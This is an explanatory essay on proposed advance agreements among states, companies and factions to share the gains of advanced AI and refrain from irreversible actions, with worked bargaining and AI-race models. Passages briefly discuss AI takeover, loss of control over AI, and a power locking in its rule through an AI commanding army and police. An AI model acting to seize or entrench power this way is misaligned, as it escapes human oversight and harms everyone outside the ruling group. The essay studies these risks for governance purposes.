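# Advance agreements among powerful actors to share the benefits of AI and refrain from irreversible actions

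## What are advance agreements about AI, and who would make them?

An advance agreement about AI is a commitment that powerful actors make before they know who will gain most from advanced AI. In the usual example, the United States and China each promise that if they are first to get superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work), they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that both governments have reason to sign, because a guarantee of 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of all of it. They write that the opportunity is temporary, because once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share.

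So far, advance agreements about AI have only been proposed. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, but this is far less than a binding agreement to share AI's benefits.

### Sharing and refraining

The US–China example contains a promise to share and a promise to refrain. Sharing could mean money, technology or a say in later decisions. Refraining means that the winner doesn't do certain things it would have the power to do, such as violating the other country's sovereignty. Much of the writing on advance agreements comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle very fast AI progress. In its *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests that nations promise not to use powerful AI to violate each other's sovereignty, whether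 by military force or by stranger means such as superhuman persuasion. A promise to refrain could also cover irreversible steps, such as claiming the resources of the solar system or building a new class of weapon.

Governments could promise to share the benefits of AI without promising to refrain from irreversible actions, or the reverse, but researchers tend to propose the two together because fear of losing makes rivals more likely to break both. A government that expects to lose everything by coming second has a strong reason to race, and to grab what it can before its rival does. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes how developers in a race invest less in safety research, resist delays for testing, and avoid methods of controlling AI that would slow it down. A believable promise to share the benefits makes losing less terrible. In Forethought's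 *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill therefore suggests that the US find ways to commit itself to sharing benefits and respecting sovereignty, so that other countries feel less need to race. He also wants to delay space settlement and restrict resource grabs beyond Earth, to keep society's options open.

Sharing is not worth much without some restraint. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A winner could keep a promise to give its rival a fifth of the Earth's economy, claim everything else in the solar system, and leave the rival with a negligible share of the total.

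### How a short lead could become a permanent one

Advance agreements matter much more if AI progress becomes extremely fast. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress take months or a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for one on growth rates. Total research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while by their estimate the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small part of the work. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate, and they think a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years is likely.

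To show what that would be like, they replay the years after 1925 at ten times the speed. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. But people and institutions would not speed up to match. For them it would be as if technology had kept its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

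AI was already improving quickly when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025. Developers had multiplied the computation used to train leading models by about 4.5 each year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a model of a given ability by roughly two thirds a year. The AI company Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tool use, added perhaps another factor of three. Together, these trends improved the best models each year as much as a more than thirtyfold increase in training computation would have.

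Fast progress could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Holden Karnofsky reasons that if AI can produce hundreds of years of scientific advance in a few months, a country that gets there a few months early will have technology that is in effect hundreds of years ahead. He compares this to the smallish European states that took over much of the world.

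MacAskill and Moorhouse add a toy calculation. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), so its growth rate keeps rising, and a leader is one unit of time ahead on the same curve. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same head start would keep the leader about 2.7 times larger forever. The leader in this example has no better policies or scientists than the follower and pulls away only because the growth rate keeps rising. Nobody knows whether real economies would follow such a curve, and the calculation leaves out copying and theft, which often help followers catch up.

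An irreversible action is one that later generations could not undo, or could undo only with enormous difficulty. Settling other stars is the largest example. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that less than a minute of the Sun's output would be enough to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light. Almost no one who launched later could overtake them, and defenders of a star system would probably have an advantage over attackers, so whoever arrived first might keep what they found. Inventing a dangerous technology could also be irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "doomsday device" that is hard to invent but cheap and easy to build afterwards. Governments might contain such a device with enough surveillance, but they could not erase the knowledge of how to build it.

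Irreversible actions are one way to cause lock-in, in which an institution, a set of values or a division of resources stays fixed for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power might lock in a constitution. The power could train an AI with the goal of enforcing the constitution, give it control over the army and police, and store copies of it in several places. The power would periodically reload the original AI to check that the working versions had not drifted.

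Lock-in is hard to define because the people in charge may remain free to change course but never do so. MacAskill prefers a definition by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman based on uncertainty, in which a lock-in event leaves far fewer long-run outcomes as live possibilities than there were before. The rise of the US or China to lasting world dominance could count, even if the winner's government later changed a great deal.

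Two countries could use the same mechanisms to enforce a treaty, which creates a tension in the proposal. A temporary promise to refrain from irreversible actions leaves choices to later generations, but a permanent promise to share the benefits of AI takes one of those choices away by locking in a division of resources.

### Could later AI sort this out?

An obvious argument for waiting to make these agreements is that only alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend, is urgent. If superintelligence has dangerous aims of its own, it will take over and no treaty will matter. If it does what people want, they can ask it to work out a fair settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value if AI is about to transform drug discovery.

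They think it fails for many political problems, partly because some of these would arrive before superintelligence. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. Any superintelligence built later would answer to that group, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance. They expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since AI can seize power more easily with help from willing humans who already have some.

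Treaties can also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Early rules can last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

The reply most relevant to sharing is that a superintelligent adviser could draft an excellent agreement, but could not give the winner back the uncertainty that made signing attractive. A promise to share therefore has to come early if it comes at all. A promise to refrain, by contrast, can be a way of waiting for better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement, perhaps a temporary one, not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system. This would give society time to consult superintelligence about how to govern space.

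The weak point is the assumption that a winner would have no reason to share. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Even a slightly generous government might pay that without a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the important thing is to rule out a winner who gives nothing, which still supports securing a minimum beforehand. Wealth would make it easier to share money, but a winner that left a rival armed and independent would give up its dominance, however rich it was.

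### Who could sign

Most proposals are for agreements between states. States command armies and write laws, but no higher authority exists to hold them to a treaty. Fin Moorhouse describes this problem in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match skilled people at most intellectual work.) Countries often keep agreements today because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation, but neither would do much to deter a country that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word.

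A state can bind itself a little through its own law. Finnveden's list for Forethought includes, under the heading "Dubiously enforceable promises", a bill in which the US Congress makes promises to other nations. The hope is only that a law would make the US more likely to keep them.

States other than the US and China could also take part. MacAskill points out in his essay for Forethought that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips. Chip factories take a long time to build, so these countries would have bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They may have much less to offer later, so they have reason to negotiate early.

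Companies build most frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and one of them could reach superintelligence before any government. Unlike states, companies answer to courts, so they can sign enforceable contracts or adopt a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. But legal enforcement is weakest when the most is at stake. In most common-law countries, according to Forethought's 2026 analysis, a party generally cannot sign away income it expects from a contract that does not exist yet. Having a neutral third party hold the assets does not solve this, because a company cannot deposit wealth it has not received. A company that became more powerful than its own government would also have little to fear from that government's courts.

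Factions within a state could make advance agreements too. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that almost everyone in the US might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that kind of power, those people will work harder to keep it. Factions have more ways to bind one another than states do, including constitutions, elections and courts, but these all depend on people. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or switch sides. An automated army that obeys one leader would remove that check. An agreement among factions would therefore have to settle who controls the state's AI systems before anyone has such an army.

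Most of the world's population belongs to none of these groups. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. She shares the risk from superintelligence whether or not she agrees to it, so in fairness she should also share the benefits, but an agreement between two superpowers could leave her with none.

### Where the idea came from

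Concern for people like her was part of the early argument, which Bostrom and colleagues first circulated in 2016. They borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. They argued that real people are behind a partial veil because nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Most actors also care less about each extra unit of wealth as they get richer. An insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the gains would therefore be to almost everyone's advantage. They presented this as a direction for policy and left the design of actual policies to others.

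Karnofsky's Cold Takes overview suggested that two equally matched rivals might agree in advance to share resources and territory, and so avoid a winner-take-all contest. He wrote "I really don't know" about what such a deal would look like or whether anyone could enforce it. Finnveden's 2024 list for Forethought gave more detail on possible terms, including a default division of future resources and a say for other nations in major decisions. It also proposed a norm against a "first strike", under which no country or company should start an intelligence explosion unless another has already done so or most other nations agree.

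In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse connected the idea to timing, and in March 2026 Moorhouse modelled it numerically in an analysis for Forethought. These writers know one another's work well (Finnveden thanks MacAskill for discussions, for example), so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the idea separately. They also acknowledge that it would be difficult, and Moorhouse guesses that resource-sharing deals between major powers are both the most promising kind of early deal and the least tractable.

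## Why might rivals gain by agreeing before they know who will win?

People buy house insurance because they don't know whether their house will burn down. The homeowner pays a little each year to avoid ruin, and the insurer makes a small profit on average, so both are better off. No insurer will sell the policy once the house is on fire. Two rivals can insure each other against losing in much the same way, as long as neither knows which of them will win.

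In an example from Moorhouse's 2026 analysis for Forethought, one person will get 100 units of resources and another will get 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger share. Both are risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit matters less to them than the one before. Moorhouse represents this by valuing resources at their square root. The gamble is worth 7.5 on average to each person, halfway between √100 and √25. If they agree beforehand to split the 125 units evenly, each is sure to get 62.5, which is worth about 7.9. The agreement creates no new resources, and both gain only because they no longer face the risk.

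The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that someone values as much as the gamble. Here it is 56.25 units, because the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. Each person would accept any guaranteed share above that. Giving both people 56.25 units takes 112.5, leaving a surplus of 12.5 that they can divide however they like.

### A model with two great powers

Moorhouse then applies this to the US and China. The US has probability p of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and China has probability 1 − p. Each country controls 10 units of resources today. The winner will control 10,000 and the loser will fall to 1. Both countries value resources by their logarithm to base 10, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

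Without a deal, the expected utility of the US is

p × log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − p) × log₁₀(1) = 4p,

because the first logarithm is 4 and the second is 0. A guaranteed amount with the same utility is 10^(4p) units, so this is the US's certainty equivalent. China's is 10^(4(1 − p)). When the odds are even, both come to 10², or 100 units. Each country would therefore give up a 50% chance of 10,000 units in return for anything over 100 guaranteed. The surplus is whatever remains of the total after both have received their minimums:

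S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

Both countries prefer an even split to a race as long as the US's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. A deal is still possible if that chance is 99%, but the US would insist on at least 91% of everything, and China would settle for almost nothing.

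The calculation shows which deals both sides would accept, but not which one they would choose. At even odds, a deal could give either country anything from 1% to 99%, and both would still prefer it to the race. That leaves them much to argue about, and each has good reason to bargain hard over a division that might last forever.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources with a 20% chance of all of them. In this model, the guarantee is 2,000 units, and the parties would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 10^0.8, or about 6, units. The two options pay out almost the same on average, so the case for preferring the guarantee depends entirely on how much the parties dislike risk.

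### Why the surplus shrinks with time

Suppose that today each country has a 50% chance of winning, and that by next year one of them will have a 90% chance. Nobody knows which one it will be. The surplus is 9,800 units now and will be 6,016 next year, whichever country pulls ahead.

Moorhouse proves that the surplus shrinks on average from any starting odds. The proof has two parts. The first is that p is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value:

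E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ.

If both countries expected the US's chance of winning to rise from 60% to 70% by next year, they would already put it at 70%. New information can still change their estimate, but they cannot predict in which direction.

The second part is that the surplus is concave in p, which means that its graph curves downward everywhere, like a hill. Its second derivative is −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), which is always negative. On a curve like this, a step away from even odds loses more surplus than an equal step towards them gains. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, it follows that

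E[S(pₜ₊₁) | pₜ] ≤ S(pₜ).

An example, not taken from Moorhouse's analysis, shows how this works when one side is already ahead. Suppose the US has a 90% chance of winning, and next year's news will move that to either 85% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus would rise from 6,016 to 7,484 at 85% and fall to 3,688 at 95%. The average is about 5,586, so both sides should expect a smaller surplus next year, even though the odds might become more equal.

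The US might still prefer to wait. Suppose the two countries divide the surplus equally whenever they sign. If they sign now, the US gets about 6,989 units. If they sign next year, it gets either 6,254 or 8,154, for an average of 7,204. Because the US dislikes risk, it values that prospect the same as a guaranteed 7,141, which is still more than it would get today. China's expected share would fall from 3,011 to 2,796, so China would rather sign now.

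Moorhouse suggests a side payment, with China offering the US a larger share for signing now. He reasons that the extra share can come from the surplus that waiting would destroy. This is slightly misleading, because a deal signed next year would still divide the same 10,000 units. Both countries gain from signing now because it removes the risk about how large their shares will be. China could offer the US 7,204 units immediately, which is what the US would get on average by waiting, and keep 2,796 for itself. The US would accept, because the uncertain later deal is worth only 7,141 guaranteed units to it. China would also benefit, because the later deal is worth only about 2,630 guaranteed units to China.

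In this example, the two countries would lose the equivalent of only about 229 units out of 10,000 by waiting, if they were certain to sign next year. A much greater danger is that one of them wins before they sign.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) imagined a community of risk-averse people who own different assets and don't yet know which will prove valuable. They would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading, because an early announcement would make some of them rich and others poor before they could share the risk. Hirshleifer added that news is also useful if it helps people decide what to produce. News about AI could show both which country is ahead and how dangerous the technology is. A government might reasonably wait to learn about the danger, even though learning who is ahead would make a deal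 harder.

### Confidence and ambition

In Moorhouse's model, the two countries agree on the odds. Real rivals may each think they are likely to win, with estimates that add up to more than 100%. Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at q, and they consider an even split of 5,000 units each. With logarithmic utility, the split is worth log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, and the race is worth 4q. Each side therefore prefers the split if q is below about 92.5%.

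The limit is much lower if the parties mind risk less. With square-root utility, the split is worth √5,000, or about 70.7, and the race is worth 100q + (1 − q), so the limit is about 70%. If a country values resources in direct proportion to their amount, the limit is about 50%. Once both sides are above the limit, no other division will work either, because each side would need more than half.

The table below gives the results of these calculations, which use Moorhouse's payoffs of 10,000 and 1 but are not his own. Economists measure dislike of risk with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone indifferent to risk and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. The top row uses 1.4, which US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

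| How each side values resources | Guaranteed units worth a 20% chance of winning | Guaranteed units worth a 50% chance | An even split appeals to both if each puts its own chance below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-aversion index of 1.4 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 99% |
| Logarithm (index of 1) | 6.3 | 100 | 92.5% |
| Square root (index of 0.5) | 433 | 2,550 | 70% |
| In proportion (index of 0) | 2,001 | 5,000 | 50% |

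The federal figure is meant for weighing gains and losses to ordinary people. Additional gains might lose value more slowly for a head of government, who could have plenty of use for more territory, than for a person with a good income. If leaders are closer to the bottom of the table than the top, a little overconfidence about winning is enough to leave no deal that both sides would accept.

Overconfidence is also common. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfidence in war, reviews psychological research in which most people exaggerate their abilities and control over events, and adds that groups and states seem, if anything, worse than individuals. Two governments that each put their chance of winning at 75% would accept an even split if they had logarithmic utility but refuse it if they had square-root utility.

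Hirshleifer uses horse racing to show that overconfident rivals will pay for a contest even when rivals who agreed about the odds would pay to avoid finding out who is fastest. Suppose a race costs $100 to stage and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is certain of his horse expects to win $90 by betting on it, which is too little to pay for the race alone. But several owners who are each certain of their own horses will share the cost.

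Disagreement about something other than who will win can sometimes help rivals reach a deal. OscarD, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), an online summary of Moorhouse's analysis, proposes that the US and China build a superintelligence together and let it reflect on moral questions. Each government presumably believes that fair reflection would favour its own political system, so each would expect to do well. OscarD also prefers this to dividing the universe into two camps, which might threaten or fight each other.

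Unlimited ambition is harder to deal with than overconfidence, because correcting a leader's beliefs would not change it. A leader might care so much about supremacy that the second half of the world's resources would be worth more to them than the first. If a leader's utility rose with the square of their resources, they would reject an even split whenever they thought their chance of winning was above 25%. Two such leaders who correctly believed they had even odds would both choose to race.

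They might still have a reason to cooperate if racing made the total smaller. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a smaller share of a much larger total can be worth more than the expected winnings from a contest in which rivals sabotage each other. In Moorhouse's model, a race might destroy a fifth of the 10,000 units of resources and leave the winner with 8,000. A country indifferent to risk would then accept an even split of the full 10,000 unless it thought its chance of winning was above about 62%.

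### Would the winner take nearly everything?

In the model, the winner gets 10,000 times as much as the loser. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces the expectation of such a large advantage to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that a lead of months could be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. The leader could, for example, use cyberattacks to disable the other side's ability to retaliate. Deterrent forces are also slow to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, which has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031. The class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI finds a weakness in such a system, the navy may not be able to redesign it in time.

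Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate. They reason that very advanced AI might defeat a rival with only today's systems but fail against one slightly behind. For example, a country at level 30 on some scale of ability might dominate only if its rival were stuck at level 15. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, and slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly AI helps to manufacture them.

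Getting far enough ahead may also be difficult. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, or steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale. A company at level five could withstand the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state, but in 2025 most observers put AI companies at level two or three. And a country that saw its rival about to win could sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

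An intelligence explosion might overcome all of this by quickly widening the gap, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would have won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of these points as conclusive. For example, better security could stop theft, and AI might help provide it.

Experts also disagree about how AGI would affect the nuclear balance. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether AGI would fundamentally change that balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction.

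These doubts affect the case for a deal in different ways. Suppose that the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000. With logarithmic utility and even odds, the race would be worth 3,000 guaranteed units to each country instead of 100, and the surplus from a deal would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. The danger of losing control strengthens the case for a deal, provided that the deal makes that loss less likely. If there were a 20% chance that AI left both countries with 1 unit, each country's chance of winning would drop to 40%, and the race would be worth only about 40 units to each instead of 100.

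Governments will act on what they believe powerful AI makes possible, even if they are wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes foreign governments' fear of "trampling", meaning that a US with powerful AI might threaten their country's survival. A government with that fear might even risk nuclear war to stop the US from developing such AI first. It would also have a strong motive to sign a sharing agreement, even if a decisive advantage turned out to be impossible.

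### What governments value

The model treats each country as one person with one set of preferences, as is common in work on the subject. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, also treats the US and China as two players. In the simplest version of Root's model, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other.

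A deal could benefit the US as a whole enormously while offering little to the people with the power to sign it. A president who agreed to give up half of the future benefits of AI would take the blame immediately, and the gains from the deal might arrive under a successor. Officials who expected to run the country after a victory might want to race even if the average citizen would be far better off with a deal. An AI company's shareholders would also have their own view.

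Logarithmic utility also depends only on what a country has, not on what its rival has. That is reasonable for medicine or food, but a country with 5,000 units is much more secure if its rival has 1 unit than if its rival also has 5,000. A government that judged its safety by comparison might refuse a 40% share that would make its citizens very rich, because its rival would get the other 60%.

Some evidence suggests that states treat agreements as insurance. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* uses a formal model to predict that states will put time limits on treaties more often when the future is more uncertain and when they are more risk-averse. The predictions held up on a random sample of international agreements. This supports the assumption that states dislike risk, though far less was at stake in those treaties than the future of the solar system. The states also insured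 themselves by using time limits to keep a way out, which is different from accepting a permanent division of resources.

### Trades about other kinds of uncertainty

Moorhouse describes two more kinds of trade that people could make only while they are uncertain. In the first, they don't know how large the total will be. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Annie is indifferent to risk and Bob is risk-averse, with logarithmic utility, so Bob promises Annie 30 units if there is a boom and she promises him 8 if there isn't. Annie's expected holdings rise from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his uncertain prospects rises from 31.6 to 35.5. In the second kind, people don't know which moral views are right. Suppose Ava and Ben have 50 units each, and Ava thinks there is a 10% chance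 that a certain moral theory is right, in which case resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally whether or not it is right. Ava promises Ben 6 units if the theory is wrong, and he promises her all 50 of his if it is right. This nearly doubles the good she expects to do and leaves Ben slightly better off. An AI that both trusted could later judge whether the theory was right. Ava could gain more by trading with many people, but because she is buying claims on an event with a one-in-ten chance, her expected impact could never grow by more than about ten times, however much good the theory implied resources could do. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Forethought and finm, was sceptical of sorting deals into kinds like these and guessed that truly wise ones would look quite different.

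### The veil of ignorance

Bostrom and colleagues compared uncertainty about who will build advanced AI to Rawls's veil of ignorance. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used a related idea to show that if people choose a social arrangement without knowing their position in it, and each maximises expected utility, they will all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. Rawls argued in 1971 that people in this position would be more cautious and choose the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best.

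In Moorhouse's model, both rules produce an even split if the two countries are given equal weight, but actual bargaining does so only when they are equally likely to win. If the US and China divided the surplus equally, China would get about 30% of all resources when its chance of winning was 10%, and about 4% when its chance was 1%. Moorhouse concludes that, in general, agreements made when the parties are more equally ignorant of the outcome should do more for everyone's welfare, whereas later ones will reflect bargaining power.

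The comparison fails for people outside the negotiation, such as the girl in the Azerbaijani village. A leader in Beijing may not know whether China will win, but knows they will not become her. An online essay, *the singularity is a veil of ignorance*, tries to extend the veil by arguing that the more AI changes the world, the less anyone can rely on their present position, so people should organise society as if they might become any member of it. This may be a good moral principle, but negotiators in Washington and Beijing have little selfish reason to follow it.

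The political economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan proposed a more modest "veil of uncertainty", in which people know who they are but not how a rule will affect them. *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements* (Kolstad 2005) tests this idea with a model of two countries that could cut pollution. Each country's benefit from the cuts is random and initially unknown. Kolstad measures the difficulty of reaching agreement by how much a reluctant country would have to be paid to sign. If the two countries' costs are fairly similar, neither needs a payment while the benefits are unknown. Once the benefits are known, one country may find that it has little to gain and demand compensation. In the model, the expected payment is always larger after the countries learn their benefits than before.

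Kolstad assumes the countries are indifferent to risk. Early agreement is easier in this model because cutting pollution makes the two countries better off in total, and because neither knows which of them will lose. Ambitious rivals who didn't mind risk could therefore still find it easier to agree early about AI if the agreement also produced a joint gain, such as fewer accidents.

Other research on treaties suggests that uncertainty can instead hinder agreement. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of a century of public health agreements, which found that countries rarely cooperate systematically while the costs are clear and the benefits uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo (2012), in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, design a system of payments between countries that reduces the harm that learning who gains can do to an agreement, and can even turn it into a benefit.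 With AI, however, the winner would have to make the payments, and would have little reason to start once it had won.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Rivals can agree more easily when they don't know who will gain, but less easily when they don't know what an agreement will achieve. AI creates both kinds of uncertainty. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* observes that the prospect of radical change is a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes them difficult to write.

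## Would sharing the gains make an AI race less dangerous?

Besides protecting the loser, sharing the gains might make the race itself safer by giving developers less reason to neglect safety. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this. Sharing helps in all of them, but the portion of the prize that rivals would have to share varies from model to model.

### Cutting safety to gain speed

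Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team that takes fewer precautions is therefore more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster.

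Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

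s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the danger disappears. With five teams, the same fall in enmity only reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

Knowing more about a rival can increase the danger. If the two teams in the first example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and two closely matched teams push each other towards taking none. This complicates any agreement that relies on inspections, because inspectors might reveal how close the race is.

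### Would companies sign, and would they stay?

In this model, a promise to share works by reducing enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a windfall clause under which the winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. Every firm gets some satisfaction from the donations, whoever makes them. The firms' "donation enmity", d, is 0 if they value donated money as much as their own winnings and 1 if they think the donations are as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the value of winning by 1 − τd, and multiplies enmity by

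(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

An example with made-up numbers shows why a firm might sign. Suppose the two teams above are firms that start with a 50% chance of disaster, and d is 0.2. Without a clause, each firm's expected payoff is 0.25. If both pledge five ninths of the prize, enmity falls to 0.5 and neither firm cuts safety. Each firm's expected payoff then rises to about 0.67, even though it has promised to give away more than half of any winnings, because the two are no longer likely to destroy the prize.

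Bova and colleagues find that early clauses can guarantee full safety while benefiting every firm, and that firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which stops firms from leaving the sacrifice to others. Each firm must choose between everyone joining and nobody joining. But a single refusal cancels the clause, so a company that expects to win easily can block it.

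They also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. In the example, the firm that is behind always wants to keep the clause. So does a firm with a narrow lead, because the clause lets it take more precautions without being overtaken. Only a firm with a very large lead would rather leave, since it could be careful without the clause. This happens about 1% of the time when μ is 1, and about 31% of the time when μ is 2 and large leads are more common.

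This result applies to withdrawal before anyone has won. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might still refuse to pay.

### Why a small share might achieve little

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a less encouraging answer with a different model, first posted in December 2025. Two countries are deciding when to deploy AGI. If it works safely, it is worth V in total. The probability of this is π, which increases with more safety research. If it fails, both countries suffer damage D. The country that deploys first pays a cost I, and the other country gets a share S of the benefits. Their expected payoffs are:

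Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each country wants to deploy first as soon as leading is worth more than following. The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and the countries rush to deploy once V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold, because a country gains nothing by holding back if its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI and both will suffer the consequences.

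Suppose that I is 10, π is 50%, D is 1,000 and the winner takes everything. Each country tries to deploy first if V is above 20. But the leader expects to benefit only if V is above 1,020, and the two countries together only if V is above 2,020. When V is between 20 and 1,020, the leader deploys despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

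An equal split removes the rush completely. If S is a half, then 1 − 2S is zero, and no prize is large enough to make leading better than following. Smaller shares do surprisingly little, as the same example shows:

| Share promised to the second country | Value of AGI above which both rush to deploy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 20% | 33 |
| 40% | 100 |
| 49% | 1,000 |
| 49.5% | 2,000 |
| 50% | No limit |

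The guaranteed 20% in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* might be excellent insurance for the loser, but here it would barely slow the race. Tan derives the share needed to prevent deployment until both countries together can expect to benefit:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In this example it is about 49.5%, and it gets closer to half as the possible damage grows.

The two models differ so much because they make different assumptions about the rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that cuts safety adds to the danger, so it has some reason to be careful. In Tan's model, each country expects that if it waits, the other will deploy an equally unsafe AI, so the damage terms cancel. If the rival would wait too, both could use the time for safety research, and the terms would no longer cancel. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so each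 side should expect the other to keep accelerating.

With an equal split, the second country would get half the benefits without paying to deploy, so each might wait for the other. Tan regards too much delay as much less dangerous than too little. A harder problem arises if each country thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%. Each then expects to avoid 100 units of damage by going first, at a cost of 10, so it would want to go first even with an equal split. The worse it thought a catastrophe would be, the more it would hurry.

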